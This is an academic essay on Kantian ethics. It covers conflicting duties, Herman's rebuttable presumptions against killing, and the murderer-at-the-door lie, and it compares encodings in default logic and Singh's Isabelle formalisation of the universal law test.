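According to Timmermann, conflicting grounds arise only among ethical duties, which Kant distinguishes from duties of right, such as paying one's debts. Kant's contrast between need and right fits this view. The debt to the rich creditor would then be a duty from the start, and the friend's distress could never defeat it. A programmer would write the duty to repay as a strict rule instead of a highly ranked default.

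But strict rules led to a contradiction when someone had promised to pay both a lender and a surgeon and had too little money. Suppose he could have paid both until thieves robbed him on the way. Donagan's explanation doesn't apply, because the debtor did nothing wrong. If duties cannot conflict, he can't have both a duty to pay the lender in full tonight and a duty to pay the surgeon in full tonight, yet nothing about either debt explains why that one should lapse. It seems better to treat both debts as grounds for duties. A perfect duty can then fail to bind because of another, which is compatible with Kant's definition.

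This brings Kant close to Ross, who also thought that considerations conflict and that only one action is a duty in the end. Salam resists the comparison because Kant ranks grounds by kind. But the ranking doesn't settle a conflict between two debts, or between two imperfect duties, such as gratitude to a benefactor and kindness to a stranger in greater need. Timmermann admits it is difficult to say in theory what makes some grounds stronger than others.

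*Ein Konflikt in der Maxime* (2023), which compares Kant with Christian Wolff, Alexander Baumgarten and the Jesuit casuists, holds that resolving a conflict depends partly on whether the moral theory is consistent and partly on how conscientiously the agent judges. Within a single kind of duty, then, Kant's agent has to do roughly what Ross recommends. Kant and Ross would still disagree about the rich creditor, because Ross would presumably let you delay repaying him if your friend's distress were serious enough.

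## Killing for gain and killing in self-defence: prohibitions as rebuttable presumptions

The duty not to kill seems among the strictest, yet most people think that you may kill an attacker if nothing else will stop him. A ban without exceptions forbids this, while a prima facie duty permits it but may permit too much else. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment*, Barbara Herman (1993) proposes something in between. She urges readers to stop treating Kant's ethics as a system of rules of duty. On her account, the universal law test produces presumptions against acting in certain ways for certain kinds of reason, rather than a list of forbidden acts. A justification of the right kind can rebut such a presumption by showing that the case is different, which need not involve outweighing anything.

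### An uncle and an attacker

Suppose you will inherit a house when your uncle dies, and killing him would be the easiest way to get one. Your maxim is to kill people when that is a convenient way to get what you want. It is hard to explain why this maxim fails Kant's test, since we can conceive of a world in which everyone acts on it. On Korsgaard's reading, it fails because murderers could not hope to keep their gains if everyone did the same. Donald Wilson replies in *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* that this explanation treats murder as unfair to people who refrain from killing, and so misses what is wrong with it.

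Herman's explanation in "Murder and Mayhem" starts from the value of rational agency, the capacity to set ends and act for reasons. As Wilson summarises it, nobody can will a world of routine violence, because everyone needs a living, working body to act effectively. If you kill your uncle for his house, you treat his agency as worth less than the house.

The test has shown that convenience doesn't justify killing, but other reasons remain untested. You therefore begin any later deliberation with the presumption that killing needs a justification, and that no reason of the same kind as convenience can provide one.

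Suppose a stranger attacks you with a knife and you can stop him only by killing him. Your maxim is to kill when that is the only way to stop someone from killing you. You could will that everyone act on this maxim, since it threatens only people who are trying to kill somebody. It also doesn't seem to undervalue agency, because you are protecting your own from someone who is trying to destroy it. If so, the attack rebuts the presumption against killing.

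You may kill the attacker, but not simply because you would otherwise die. Suppose that you will die without a new liver, and your uncle's is the only match. You want to live just as much as you did when the stranger attacked you, and killing your uncle would save you just as surely, but you may not kill him. So the strength of your desire to live can't be what justifies killing the attacker.

Jeff McMahan writes in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994) that we are confident that killing in self-defence can be permissible, but uncertain why it is an exception to the prohibition on killing. The uncertainty matters when your attacker doesn't know what he is doing because someone has drugged him. You may kill him if the threat he poses is enough to justify it, but not if only an attacker's guilt can justify killing.

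### Noticing that an act needs a justification

Someone must formulate a maxim before Kant's test can apply to it, and people can describe the same act in many ways. *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2022) discusses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who pumps poisoned water into a house full of Nazis. He can truthfully say that he is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the inhabitants, and the maxim "I will move my arm" passes the test easily.

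Herman's solution is what she calls rules of moral salience. These pick out the morally relevant features of an act, so that the man at the pump sees that he is killing people and looks for a justification. They don't settle whether the killing is wrong, and Herman says they are not themselves moral rules. They also make it harder to pass the test by tailoring a maxim to irrelevant details.

People learn these rules as they grow up, and a society can teach bad ones. Someone brought up to regard slaves as property may never notice that beating a slave needs a justification. Herman therefore tries to ground the rules in what Kant calls the fact of reason, our consciousness of the moral law. She thinks this makes us aware of ourselves as moral agents, and so of the conditions that human agency depends on. Vaccarino Bremner objects that Kant moves directly from this fact to the principle of universal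 law, so the fact doesn't look like a separate source of rules about salience. She turns instead to Kant's account of reflective judgment, in which a person looks for a general concept or principle that fits a particular case. On her view, noticing new features can lead someone to revise a maxim.

Onora O'Neill thinks that noticing such features is important but comes before practical judgment. Someone who has noticed bullying still has to decide whether to intervene. Vaccarino Bremner answers that judging something to be bullying rather than teasing already suggests that one should intervene. Vaccarino Bremner seems to be right, and the same is true of a logic, since a programmer who decides which facts count as killing has settled many cases before any rule about killing applies.

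### How a presumption differs from a prima facie duty

Ross's account and the presumption account both allow you to kill the attacker, but they differ in what else can defeat the prohibition. Ross has no formula that would stop a large enough good from outweighing a harm. Adding more reasons of the wrong kind doesn't rebut a presumption. For example, if gaining one house doesn't justify killing your uncle, gaining ten doesn't either. In *Duty and Deontology*, Herman says that lives and limbs are "not available for advantage calculations".

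It is less clear whether benefits to other people are also the wrong kind of reason for killing. According to the Berkley Center's *Barbara Herman’s Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar*, Herman said that perfect duties override self-interest, whereas rights also override public welfare. If your uncle has a right to life, you may not kill him for the house even if he has left it to a hospital that badly needs the money.

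An overridden prima facie duty leaves the agent with compunction and something to make up for. A rebutted presumption need not leave either, because the presumption was against killing for gain, and someone who kills in self-defence has not done that. But on Herman's later account, the value behind a duty still guides the agent as circumstances change. If the attacker drops his knife, you have to stop, and if he is bleeding, you should presumably call an ambulance. You owe him this because his agency still matters, even though you have done nothing you need to make up for.

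Neither Ross nor Herman lets people invent defeaters to suit themselves. Ross's agent judges which duty is weightier, while Herman's must find a justification that fits the value behind the presumption, which can take much thought. *Critical discussion of recent work in Kantian ethics* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2023) contrasts this with Timmermann's reading of Kant, on which we know what is right and the difficulty lies in choosing it. If Timmermann is right, a nephew who deliberates at length about whether he may kill his uncle is probably looking for an excuse.

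### Removing reasons from consideration

In Raz's terms, Colin's promise about his son's schooling is an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act for certain other reasons. A judge who must impose a minimum sentence has to set aside the reasons for leniency. These remain good reasons, so the judge may regret the sentence.

Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* defends the idea but rejects Raz's focus on motives. A promise to collect a friend from the airport commits you to being there, but not to having any particular motive. People also can't choose their motives at will, an objection Ross had already made to Kant. Adams therefore treats exclusion as a matter of justification, where an excluded reason no longer helps justify a particular kind of choice. For example, a teacher must not mark students according to how much she likes them, so even liking one of them enormously doesn't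 justify giving him one extra mark.

This seems a good model for the place of inclination in a perfect duty. Someone who would love to have his uncle's house but leaves his uncle alone has not made an exception for himself, though he would make one if he took that desire to justify killing.

Neither Herman nor Adams offers an encoding in Horty's logic, but we can construct one with four defaults, each of them about a particular act:

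- **Prohibition:** if an act would kill someone, do not do it.
- **Gain:** if an act would benefit you, do it.
- **Exclusion:** if an act would kill someone, Gain is out.
- **Defence:** if killing someone is the only way to stop them from killing you, Prohibition is out.

When you consider killing your uncle in his sleep, Exclusion removes Gain, so nothing opposes Prohibition. In the only extension, you do not kill him. This result does not require ranking Prohibition above Gain, and it holds even if Gain ranks higher, because an excluded default cannot defeat another. Gain is still a reason to ask your uncle to lend you the house.

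When the stranger attacks you, Defence removes Prohibition and Exclusion still removes Gain. The theory then implies no duty to kill him and no duty to refrain, so you may do either, just as drivers at the U-turn sign may turn or not.

One might think that ranking Prohibition above Gain would do just as well as excluding Gain. It does while your uncle is asleep, but suppose that he is the one who attacks you:

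| Situation | Prohibition ranked above Gain | Gain excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Your uncle is asleep | Do not kill him | Do not kill him |
| Your uncle is trying to kill you | Kill him | No duty either way |

Under the ranking, Gain is always triggered and only Prohibition defeats it. Once Defence removes Prohibition, nothing opposes Gain, so the ranking implies that you ought to kill your uncle because you would get his house. Exclusion avoids this result because the house never counts as a reason to kill him, even when killing him is permissible.

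The four defaults are still too easy to get around. A programmer could add "if killing him would settle a grudge, kill him", which would create a second extension in which you kill your sleeping uncle. A default such as "if you are angry enough, Prohibition is out" could remove the duty. Exclusion should therefore cover a whole kind of default, as Colin's promise does. When an act would kill someone, every default that appeals only to what you want is out, including any that would remove Prohibition. The programmer must also add "Exclusion is not out" to the facts, or a default based on inclination could exclude it.

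Someone then has to sort the defaults into kinds, such as inclinations and duties. "If killing him would provide for your children, kill him" appeals to something you want, but also to a duty. Classifying it as an inclination excludes it, which is the right result in the case of your uncle. But a general policy of excluding every default that appeals to something the agent wants would also exclude many genuine duties.

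### Does this capture "no exception in favour of inclination"?

The theory largely captures verdicts about acts, provided that someone has sorted the defaults correctly, but it captures less about maxims. Suppose that your uncle attacks you and you kill him for the house, delighted to have an excuse. The theory permits the killing and can't distinguish you from someone who kills only to stop the attack. Kant's test can, because a maxim includes the agent's purpose. Raz's version of exclusion, which concerns motives, is closer to Kant here than the version Adams prefers.

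Adams also allows excluded reasons to prevail in extreme cases. In one of his examples, Kelly is a vegetarian, so the tastiness of a burger doesn't count in favour of eating it. This differs from undercutting, as when something rotten in the burger stops it being tasty. Kelly's burger is still tasty, and a companion may eat it for that reason. If Kelly is starving, however, the vegetarian commitment may no longer hold, and taste can count again. Similarly, soldiers normally have to obey orders even if they think the risk to civilians is too high, but the same concern for civilians justifies refusing to commit an atrocity. Adams explains that an excluded reason can be strong enough to outweigh making the choice as a soldier at all.

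If perfect duties worked like this, someone desperate enough for a liver could set aside the ban on killing, just as Kelly sets aside vegetarianism. Kant could not accept that, because people can decide whether to be vegetarians, and often whether to be soldiers, but not whether morality applies to them. Exclusion in Horty's logic has no such limit unless someone adds a default that creates one, so it suits a strict duty better than the exclusion Adams describes.

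Imperfect duties may also require excluding inclination, though. A programmer who accepts the rigorist reading of these duties should exclude it from decisions about helping people.

### Which justifications count

The logic treats the rule "if killing one person would save five, Prohibition is out" the same way it treats Defence. A programmer needs a moral theory to choose between them, and Herman's is not easy to apply. In "Murder and Mayhem", she distinguishes coercive violence from violence that merely obstructs its victim. A man who puts a gun to your head and demands money is trying to take over your will, much as a liar does, and he violates a perfect duty. A man who kills his sleeping uncle doesn't control his uncle's will, so Herman classes the duty he violates as imperfect.

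Herman denies that such imperfect duties allow exceptions for self-interest, but Wilson thinks she leaves it unclear whether perfect duties still take priority over them. If they do, a threat is worse than a murder just because it is manipulative. If they don't, calling a duty perfect no longer indicates how strict it is. Wilson would classify both kinds of violence as violations of perfect duties, arguing that a living body is as essential to agency as independence from other people's wills. This seems better than putting murder in the same class as failing to help. The encoding works equally well with either classification.

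Critics of presumptions can also object that a rebuttable duty is not strict, which is true if strictness means that nothing can defeat the duty. Herman accepts this and says that a perfect duty need not require performance unconditionally. The duty to keep promises, for example, has built-in exemptions for disasters, threats to life, and trivial promises that turn out to have enormous effects. A presumption can still be strict in the sense of Kant's footnote, because none of these exemptions depends on what the promisor wants to do.

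Her later view is harder to reconcile with strictness. She now speaks of perfect and imperfect elements within a single duty, and allows that an urgent imperfect element, such as protecting someone's privacy, can sometimes call for breaking a promise or telling a lie. She sees no reason to assume in advance that either element always prevails. Yet Wilson quotes her as saying in the 1993 book that the value of agential integrity never permits violations for the sake of preserving life or meeting true needs. A programmer would write quite different defaults depending on which statement they followed. If enough considerations can rebut a presumption, it becomes hard to distinguish from a prima facie duty, except that inclination cannot rebut it.

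### Whether a default can do the work of a principle

A particularist could take all this as evidence that we don't need principles. Thomas Hill asks particularists what good reasons have in common. Barrish's undergraduate thesis, *The Shape of Ethics* (2018), tries to combine Kant with Dancy. Barrish finds the particularists' lack of an answer unsatisfying and suggests a Kantian one, that good reasons are those that appear in properly formulated maxims. Herman tells us more, at least about killing, by saying that killing for a house undervalues agency.

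Bagnoli (2018), in *Defeaters and practical knowledge*, also defends principles against particularists, but she distrusts default rules. She criticises Korsgaard's suggestion that we treat a maxim as provisionally universal and revise it when we meet an exception. Bagnoli imagines Martha, who returns borrowed books to their owners and has never met an exception. Martha may have been lucky, or she may be bad at noticing exceptions. Relying on the rule doesn't help her find out which, and it may even encourage her to stop thinking.

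Bagnoli holds that any particular moral reason can be defeated, but not the requirement to act on universal principles. Someone who feels the need for an exception should reconsider what they propose to do and why. On this view, killing an attacker is a new proposal that needs its own test, not an exception to a rule against killing. One could reply that defaults can store the results of such thinking. But Defence does not explain why an attack matters, and a machine with only these four defaults is in much the same position as Martha. If it meets the drugged attacker, Defence permits it to kill him, and nothing in the theory can help it work out whether it should.

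## The murderer at the door: the duty not to lie when others do wrong

In a short 1797 essay, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, Kant denied that an attack can justify lying to the attacker. This is surprising if an attack can justify killing him. The French writer Benjamin Constant had complained that a "German philosopher" considered it a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend, whom he is pursuing, is hiding in our house. Constant thought that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. Kant took himself to be the German philosopher and defended the view Constant had criticized.

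### Kant's answer to Constant

Kant assumes that you cannot avoid answering yes or no, and that someone is unjustly forcing you to speak. Timmermann explains in *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (2025) that the murderer in the traditional case carries his weapon openly and threatens to kill the householder too, so the householder cannot safely stay silent.

Kant argues that lying to the murderer wrongs mankind in general. The lie does as much as one lie can to stop people believing what others declare, and all rights based on contracts depend on that belief. It does not wrong the murderer, because he has no right to force you to speak. Kant also says that telling the truth may harm your friend by accident but does not wrong him, because he had no right to demand a lie from you.

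Suppose you say that your friend is out, and he has in fact slipped out without your noticing. The murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant thinks a court could justly hold you responsible for the death, because if you had told the truth, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he was searching the house. But if you tell the truth and your friend dies, Kant thinks no court can blame you. Klampfer uses the name "Duty-Absolves-Thesis" for the idea that doing one's duty removes responsibility for the results, and argues that none of the usual defences works, including the defence that the thesis is more plausible as a claim about legal liability.

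Constant had suggested a way to keep strict principles without absurd results. When a true principle seems not to apply, he thought, we are missing a "middle principle" that connects it to the case. For example, the principle that nobody is bound by laws he did not help to make works in a large country only if people can contribute through representatives. Kant likes this idea but insists that middle principles may only specify how a principle applies and may never make exceptions to it, because exceptions would destroy the universality that makes it a principle.

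This distinction is hard to apply. "Tell the truth to those who have a right to it" could specify whom the duty concerns, or it could be a disguised exception for murderers. Kant rejects it on either reading, since he thinks the duty is owed to everyone in all circumstances. So truthfulness, at least, is a duty he thinks nothing can defeat. This position goes well beyond the footnote in the *Groundwork*, which rules out only exceptions in favour of inclination.

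Kant adds that someone who is asked whether he means to speak the truth and first wants to consider possible exceptions is already potentially a liar. A defeasible proof of a duty always involves considering exceptions, because it has to deal with every opposing rule. To satisfy him, a programmer would have to write "do not lie" as a strict rule with no premises, like the ban on false promises in the loan example.

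### Ethics or law

Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door*, argues that Kant's essay is about what he calls right, the part of morality that a state can enforce, rather than about ethics, as most readers have thought. On her reading, Kant is asking how a court should treat the householder. On Kant's legal theory, words alone seldom take anything away from anyone, so a lie wrongs a particular person only if it damages their reputation or is part of making a contract. Lying to the murderer still does wrong in general, but Varden thinks the law can punish such a wrong only when someone lies to a public authority or on its behalf. She also holds that people who hid Jews in their homes had no duty to be truthful with the Nazis, because the Nazis were not a public authority in Kant's sense.

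Nisenbaum (2025), in *Getting at the Root of Evil*, agrees that the legal reading fits the text better but doubts that it justifies Kant's conclusion. If lying is wrong because it undermines the conditions under which people can live together under law, Kant should have considered that the murderer is already undermining them. Nisenbaum gives a qualified defence of J. G. Fichte, who discussed the same case in 1798. Fichte also forbids the lie, but he says you should tell the murderer that you owe him no answer, urge him to give up his plan, and warn him that you will defend his victim if he doesn't. Fichte suspects that people who see no alternative to lying are really afraid for their own lives.

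The legal reading does not settle whether lying to the murderer is ethically wrong. Timmermann calls the duty not to lie Kant's prime example of a strict obligation. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant condemns lying as a violation of a duty to oneself, which no court enforces.

### A murderer who hides his purpose

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that Kant's own universal law test permits the lie. Lying usually fails the test as she interprets it, because lies work only if most people in that situation are truthful. But Korsgaard imagines a murderer who conceals his plan, perhaps by letting you assume there is a family emergency. Even if everyone lied to murderers to protect their victims, this murderer would believe you, because he thinks you don't know he is a murderer, so the maxim passes. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, had a theorem prover check a version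 of this argument.

Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, objects that the murderer knows he is a murderer, so if everyone lies to murderers, he can infer that you will lie to him. Korsgaard's argument therefore needs the maxim "lie to people you *believe* to be murderers", and Pruss thinks maxims are not normally about the agent's beliefs. For example, a philanthropist who wants to fund worthwhile research would not be satisfied with research she merely believes to be worthwhile, and anyone who wanted to help her would correct her mistakes.

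Pruss is probably right about what the philanthropist values. But his test of the maxim requires us to imagine people lying even to murderers they have not recognised. Pruss accepts this because he thinks a universal law is like a law of nature and need not work through anyone's decisions. Nobody could adopt a policy of lying to unrecognised murderers, though, so the maxim fails his test because of an effect it could never have. Korsgaard's version seems closer to what would happen if everyone acted on the maxim.

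### Why Korsgaard wants two levels

Kant's formula of humanity, which forbids using people merely as means, gives a different result. Korsgaard takes it to rule out any action that the other person *cannot* agree to, whether or not he would mind. To agree to something, a person must know what is happening and have some power over it, and a lie works only if he doesn't know. She imagines someone who asks you for a loan with a false promise to repay. If you see through it and hand over the money anyway, you are making a gift or pretending to accept the promise, and neither counts as accepting a false promise. So nobody can agree to be deceived, and the formula forbids every lie, including the one to the murderer.

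This also helps explain what Kant says about consequences. If you tell people the truth, you leave them to decide what to do with it, and what they do is their responsibility. A liar tries to control their decision and so becomes responsible for the result. This reasonably explains why the liar takes on a risk, but it does less to show that the truthful householder bears no responsibility. Korsgaard herself finds it "grotesque" for someone who has given a friend away simply to say that he did his part.

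Korsgaard concludes that Kantian ethics needs two levels, like John Rawls's theory of justice. In Rawls's theory, strict principles such as equal liberty apply when people comply with them and conditions are good enough, and a more permissive principle applies otherwise. Similarly, the formula of humanity sets the standard for everyday life, but when living up to it would make you a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards. The universal law test applies at both levels, and nobody may ever violate it. Korsgaard compares this to Kant's rules of war, which let a nation fight while keeping peace as its long-term aim.

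At the second level, you have two reasons to lie to the murderer. You have a duty to help your friend, and you owe it to yourself not to let your honesty be used for evil. Korsgaard thinks that a person of good character will lie. She denies that lying here is a duty of justice, because such a duty would make us responsible for managing other people's conduct. The ideal still helps you choose between the options. If you can push the murderer off your porch without seriously hurting him, you should do that instead of lying, since it treats him more like a human being.

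Korsgaard objects to the simpler rule that we may lie when telling the truth would have very bad consequences, because it leaves open how bad they must be and makes it hard to explain why slightly bad consequences are not enough. But her own rule can excuse lies to people who mean well. She describes a philanthropist who pretends to be taking a survey so that he can find suitable people to give money to. If you know what he is doing, the universal law test permits you to lie to qualify for the money, for the same reason that it permits lying to the murderer. Korsgaard accepts this result, but says the best response is to tell him that you know what he is doing.

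The openly armed murderer in Kant's essay is a harder case. Timmermann asks why we should be allowed to lie to a deceitful murderer but not to an honest one. Korsgaard admits that her first argument does not cover a murderer who announces his plan. She recommends refusing to answer him, and says you may lie if he forces an answer out of you, just as you may defend yourself against force. But if everyone lied to openly armed murderers, the murderers would stop believing them. The lie then seems to fail the universal law test, which is supposed to be the limit we may never cross. Korsgaard could reply that your purpose is only to conceal the truth, and that an answer nobody believes still conceals it. But the murderer would then search the house, so the lie would do little to protect your friend.

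### Schapiro and the spoiled game

Tamar Schapiro explains differently how another person's wrongdoing can matter. In *Kantian rigorism and mitigating circumstances* (2006), she argues that actions can be right or wrong "in themselves" and still become corrupted in nonideal circumstances. She compares morality to a game in which a fair move counts as one only while the other person is playing, and she thinks the murderer is refusing to play. Answering him honestly would then no longer be the respectful act that honesty usually is.

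The murderer may still be playing the game. He relies on your following the rule about truthfulness, so he seems more like a player who exploits the rules, and this does not usually release the other players from them. Saarloos (2018), in *Kantian Rigorism Revised*, defends Schapiro against what he calls Cholbi's "anything-goes" objection. The objection is presumably that if the game is over, none of its rules apply, and you may do whatever you like to the murderer. It has less force against Korsgaard's theory, because the ideal still ranks your options after you have departed from it.

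### Three encodings of the lie

Korsgaard and Schapiro do not use a formal logic, but a programmer could write the case in at least three ways.

- *The duty is outweighed.* One default tells you not to lie and a stronger one tells you to save a life. *A Theory of Human Dignity* (2021) takes roughly this approach, treating the case as a conflict between principles that hold other things being equal, and choosing the lesser evil.
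- *The lie is outside the duty's scope.* The rule against lying applies only to people who are neither deceiving you nor forcing you to speak. Constant's rule has this form, and Schapiro's view is close to it if a corrupted exchange is no longer one that the duty covers.
- *A second-best obligation applies.* The duty not to lie stays in force as an ideal, and a further rule says what to do when somebody else's wrongdoing puts the ideal out of reach.

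All three lead you to lie to the murderer if you also have a duty to protect your friend. They differ in other cases. In the second row of the table, your friend will die without an operation, and you can pay for it only by making a false promise to an innocent lender.

| Situation | Outweighed | Outside the scope | Second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A murderer asks for your friend | Lie | Lie | Lie |
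| Only a false promise would pay for an operation | Lie | Do not lie | Do not lie |
| A philanthropist pretends to take a survey | Do not lie | No duty either way | Tell him that you know |

The first encoding is too permissive for a Kantian, because it lets you deceive an innocent lender whenever a life is at stake. The last column follows Korsgaard, for whom the universal law test still forbids the false promise. But the second and third encodings give other people some control over your duty. Anyone who can persuade a machine that its questioner is a murderer can get it to lie to the questioner.

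The encodings also differ in what remains after the lie. If a stronger duty outweighed the duty not to lie, you still had a reason not to lie. On Ross's view, you should then make amends to the person you lied to, but it would be absurd to owe amends to the murderer. Kant's view that the lie wrongs nobody in particular avoids this absurdity, but it also leaves nobody to compensate.

If the lie was outside the duty's scope, no unmet duty remains, so there is nothing to regret. Korsgaard's remarks about regret count against this encoding. She says that promising has some built-in exceptions, known to everyone who understands the practice, and that regret after using one would be "inappropriate and obsessive". She thinks regret is appropriate, however, after making an exception to deal with evil, even when you clearly did the right thing. Yet she also says that the formula of humanity is "inapplicable"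 to evil, which sounds like a limit on its scope. The second-best encoding explains both remarks better. The ideal no longer tells you what to do at the door, but you can regret falling short of it, and you still have reason to work towards a world in which nobody needs such lies.

### Whose breach?

This second-best obligation looks a lot like the duties of Chisholm's unhelpful neighbour. Following Korsgaard, we can rank the possibilities from best to worst:

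1. Nobody threatens your friend, and you do not lie.
2. A murderer comes, and you push him off the porch.
3. A murderer comes, and you lie to him.
4. A murderer comes, and you tell him where your friend is.

System E, the logic that ranks worlds, accepts without contradiction both that you ought not to lie and that you ought to lie if a murderer comes and you cannot fight him off. The first obligation holds because you do not lie in the best world, and the second holds because you do lie in the best world where that happens.

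But Chisholm's man could have gone to help his neighbours, whereas you cannot bring about the first world. This difference matters under Parent's test for telling exceptions from breaches. A murderer who questions you has certainly broken a duty of his own, but he can do so before you have told any lies, just as a cottage can stand on a cliff without having a fence. By this test, "if a murderer asks, lie" makes an exception to "do not lie". A real contrary-to-duty rule would be "if you have lied, admit it".

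Carmo and Jones's logic leads to the same conclusion. Its ideal obligations depend on what is possible whatever you decide, and you can't undo the murderer's arrival. So if lying is the best you can do, you *ideally* ought to lie, and doing so violates no obligation. When we consider the householder alone, the second-best obligation becomes an exception, and Korsgaard's regret can't be regret for a broken duty.

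We could instead all jointly hold a single duty, that nobody deceives or coerces anybody. Kant's texts give this some support. His kingdom of ends is an ideal for a whole community, and on the legal reading that Nisenbaum sets out, deception is incompatible with a people's having a united will. The murderer breaks the joint duty when he deceives or threatens you. The rule "if someone is deceiving or coercing people, lie if you must to stop it" then applies only after a breach, so it no longer overrides the duty. The murderer's arrival is also now within the control of the group that holds the duty, because he belongs to it. With these changes, the case formally matches Chisholm's.

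The difference reappears when we ask whose breach activates the rule. Anyone can break a joint duty, including you. If you have deceived a lender, the rule as written would let you repair the damage with another lie, when you ought to confess. To prevent this, we would have to restrict the rule to other people's breaches, but then you could again meet its condition without having broken any duty of your own.

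Your lie also doesn't count as a violation of a joint duty. The murderer has already broken that duty, and in a logic where a duty is simply kept or broken, you cannot break it again. You could regret that the group failed, but so could a neighbour who never spoke to the murderer. To account for your regret at having *lied*, the theory must give each person a separate duty not to lie. A programmer who adds this duty must still decide whether the lie to the murderer violates it or is an exception to it.

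## Lying to a liar in a theorem prover: exceptions written into the maxim

Singh's system applies Kant's universal law test to maxims, not to acts. Lying to a murderer who hides his purpose can therefore be a maxim of its own that passes the test although other lies fail it, so it doesn't have to be an exception to a ban on lying. To allow this lie in Horty's logic, a programmer has to add something that defeats the ban, but in Singh's system it may be enough to describe the maxim differently.

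### Maxims with three parts

Singh, who built the system for a bachelor's thesis at Harvard, represents a maxim as (C, A, G), or "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". For example, C might be that you are short of cash, A that you falsely promise to repay a loan, and G that you get easy money.

- You *will* a maxim if you do A whenever C holds: C → A.
- A maxim is *effective* if G comes about exactly when you will the maxim: (C → A) ↔ G.
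- A maxim *fails to universalise* if it is not effective when everyone wills it.
- A maxim is *well formed* if C does not already contain A or G.

The moral axiom is that any well-formed maxim that fails to universalise is prohibited. Singh added it to an existing implementation of Carmo and Jones's logic of conditional obligation in the theorem prover Isabelle. A counterexample search showed that the axiom doesn't follow from the base logic and is consistent with it. Singh also found that the axiom leads to contradictions if maxims don't have to be well formed. This requirement excludes maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", which couldn't guide anyone's actions anyway.

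Singh used eight tests to compare the system with the base logic alone and with a formalisation that Moshe Kroy published in 1976. Four check that the axiom adds something to the base logic, that obligations hold for everybody alike, that obligations never contradict each other, and that a duty to do two things is equivalent to a duty to do each. The other four check that the logic can represent maxims, and that it can prohibit acts that not everyone could do at once, acts that depend on a convention, such as promising, and natural acts, such as killing. Singh's system passes all eight tests, Kroy's passes two and the base logic passes none. But no test checks that the system permits anything harmless, so a system that prohibited too much could still do well.

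### What Isabelle proved about lying

Singh defines a lie as a maxim of knowingly saying something false for a goal that requires someone to believe it. Singh also assumes that if everyone lies about a statement, nobody believes it. The lie would therefore fail if everyone told it, so the axiom prohibits the maxim. Jokes are different because they can amuse people who don't believe them.

The proof that Isabelle accepted does not follow this argument. It uses the technical set-up and the axiom, but not the definition of a lie or the assumption about trust, apparently because the formula for "well formed" is much stronger than Singh's explanation of it. The formula requires "if C, then A" and "if C, then G" to be false in every possible world, and a conditional of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A well-formed maxim is therefore one whose circumstances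 always hold, but whose act the agent never does and whose goal never comes about. Everyone wills such a maxim in no possible world, so the conditional "if everyone wills it, it is not effective" is automatically true. Taken literally, the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, including maxims about jokes.

This looks like a repairable mistake. The formula could require only that C holds without A in some world and without G in some world, possibly a different one. The argument about trust should still work, and the proof would have to use that argument.

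In Singh's version of the murderer case, Bill comes to your door looking for Sara, and you say she is out. Singh makes three assumptions about belief. Your lie protects Sara only if Bill believes it. People don't believe a statement they take to be a lie. And if everyone acts on a maxim, people expect the act from anyone they think believes that the maxim's circumstances hold. These assumptions reflect Korsgaard's argument about a murderer who thinks you haven't recognised him.

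Isabelle's proof that the lie is permissible uses none of the three assumptions, only that the murderer's maxim is well formed and that there is a murderer at the door. Singh explains that the proof doesn't use the other assumptions because they are too weak to yield a prohibition. So Isabelle has not checked the part of Korsgaard's argument that matters, her explanation of why the lie would still deceive Bill.

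Failing to prove that a lie is prohibited also doesn't prove that it is permissible. The axiom prohibits maxims that fail the test, but it doesn't imply that the others are permissible. The literal definition of "well formed" creates a worse problem, because the axiom then prohibits every well-formed maxim, and Singh assumes that your own maxim is well formed. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the assumptions contradict the axiom. Isabelle can then prove anything, including that the lie is permissible.

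Even if the definition were repaired, Singh's two results would still conflict. What you tell Bill is a lie by Singh's own definition, since you say something false for a goal that requires him to believe it. The argument about trust applies to lies in any circumstances, so it prohibits this one too. To reach a different verdict, Singh drops the assumption that nobody believes what everyone lies about and uses the finer assumptions about what Bill suspects instead. So the exception for murderers depends on Singh's assumptions about belief as well as on the description of the maxim.

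### John Doe's maxim

If a maxim includes its circumstances, people can choose circumstances that help it pass. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". Few people have that name, so even if all of them lied for money, people would still believe each other, and the maxim passes. One could reply that a person's name is morally irrelevant, but Singh admits that this reply requires a way to tell which circumstances are relevant, which the system lacks.

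An innocent maxim can also fail Kant's test if it is stated with the wrong circumstances. Singh mentions critics who worry that the test forbids a man to marry a man, because if all men did so, sexual reproduction would stop. Kantians often reply that his maxim is really to marry the man he loves, which everyone could act on. The same difficulty arises when a military drone is about to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital, because someone has to decide whether the maxim should mention the hospital.

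Sanwoolu (2025) suggests that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, could make such choices, and tested this on Google's Gemini. Sanwoolu told Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for his maxim. Gemini answered that Harry was willing to use such an oven even though it wastes energy, and concluded that this maxim fails. When asked for alternatives, Gemini suggested, among others, that Harry used the oven because he couldn't afford a better one, although Sanwoolu hadn't mentioned Harry's finances. Gemini called this maxim "trickier" and gave no clear verdict. A system that can supply a missing excuse may be good at noticing context, but it could also be good at tailoring maxims to excuse an action.

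### Leaving circumstances out

Olson avoids John Doe's maxim by leaving circumstances out of maxims, at least until there is a safe way to include them. Olson universalises a maxim by replacing names with variables, so Karli's plan to deceive Jan for travel money becomes a law that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The same step would remove John Doe's name.

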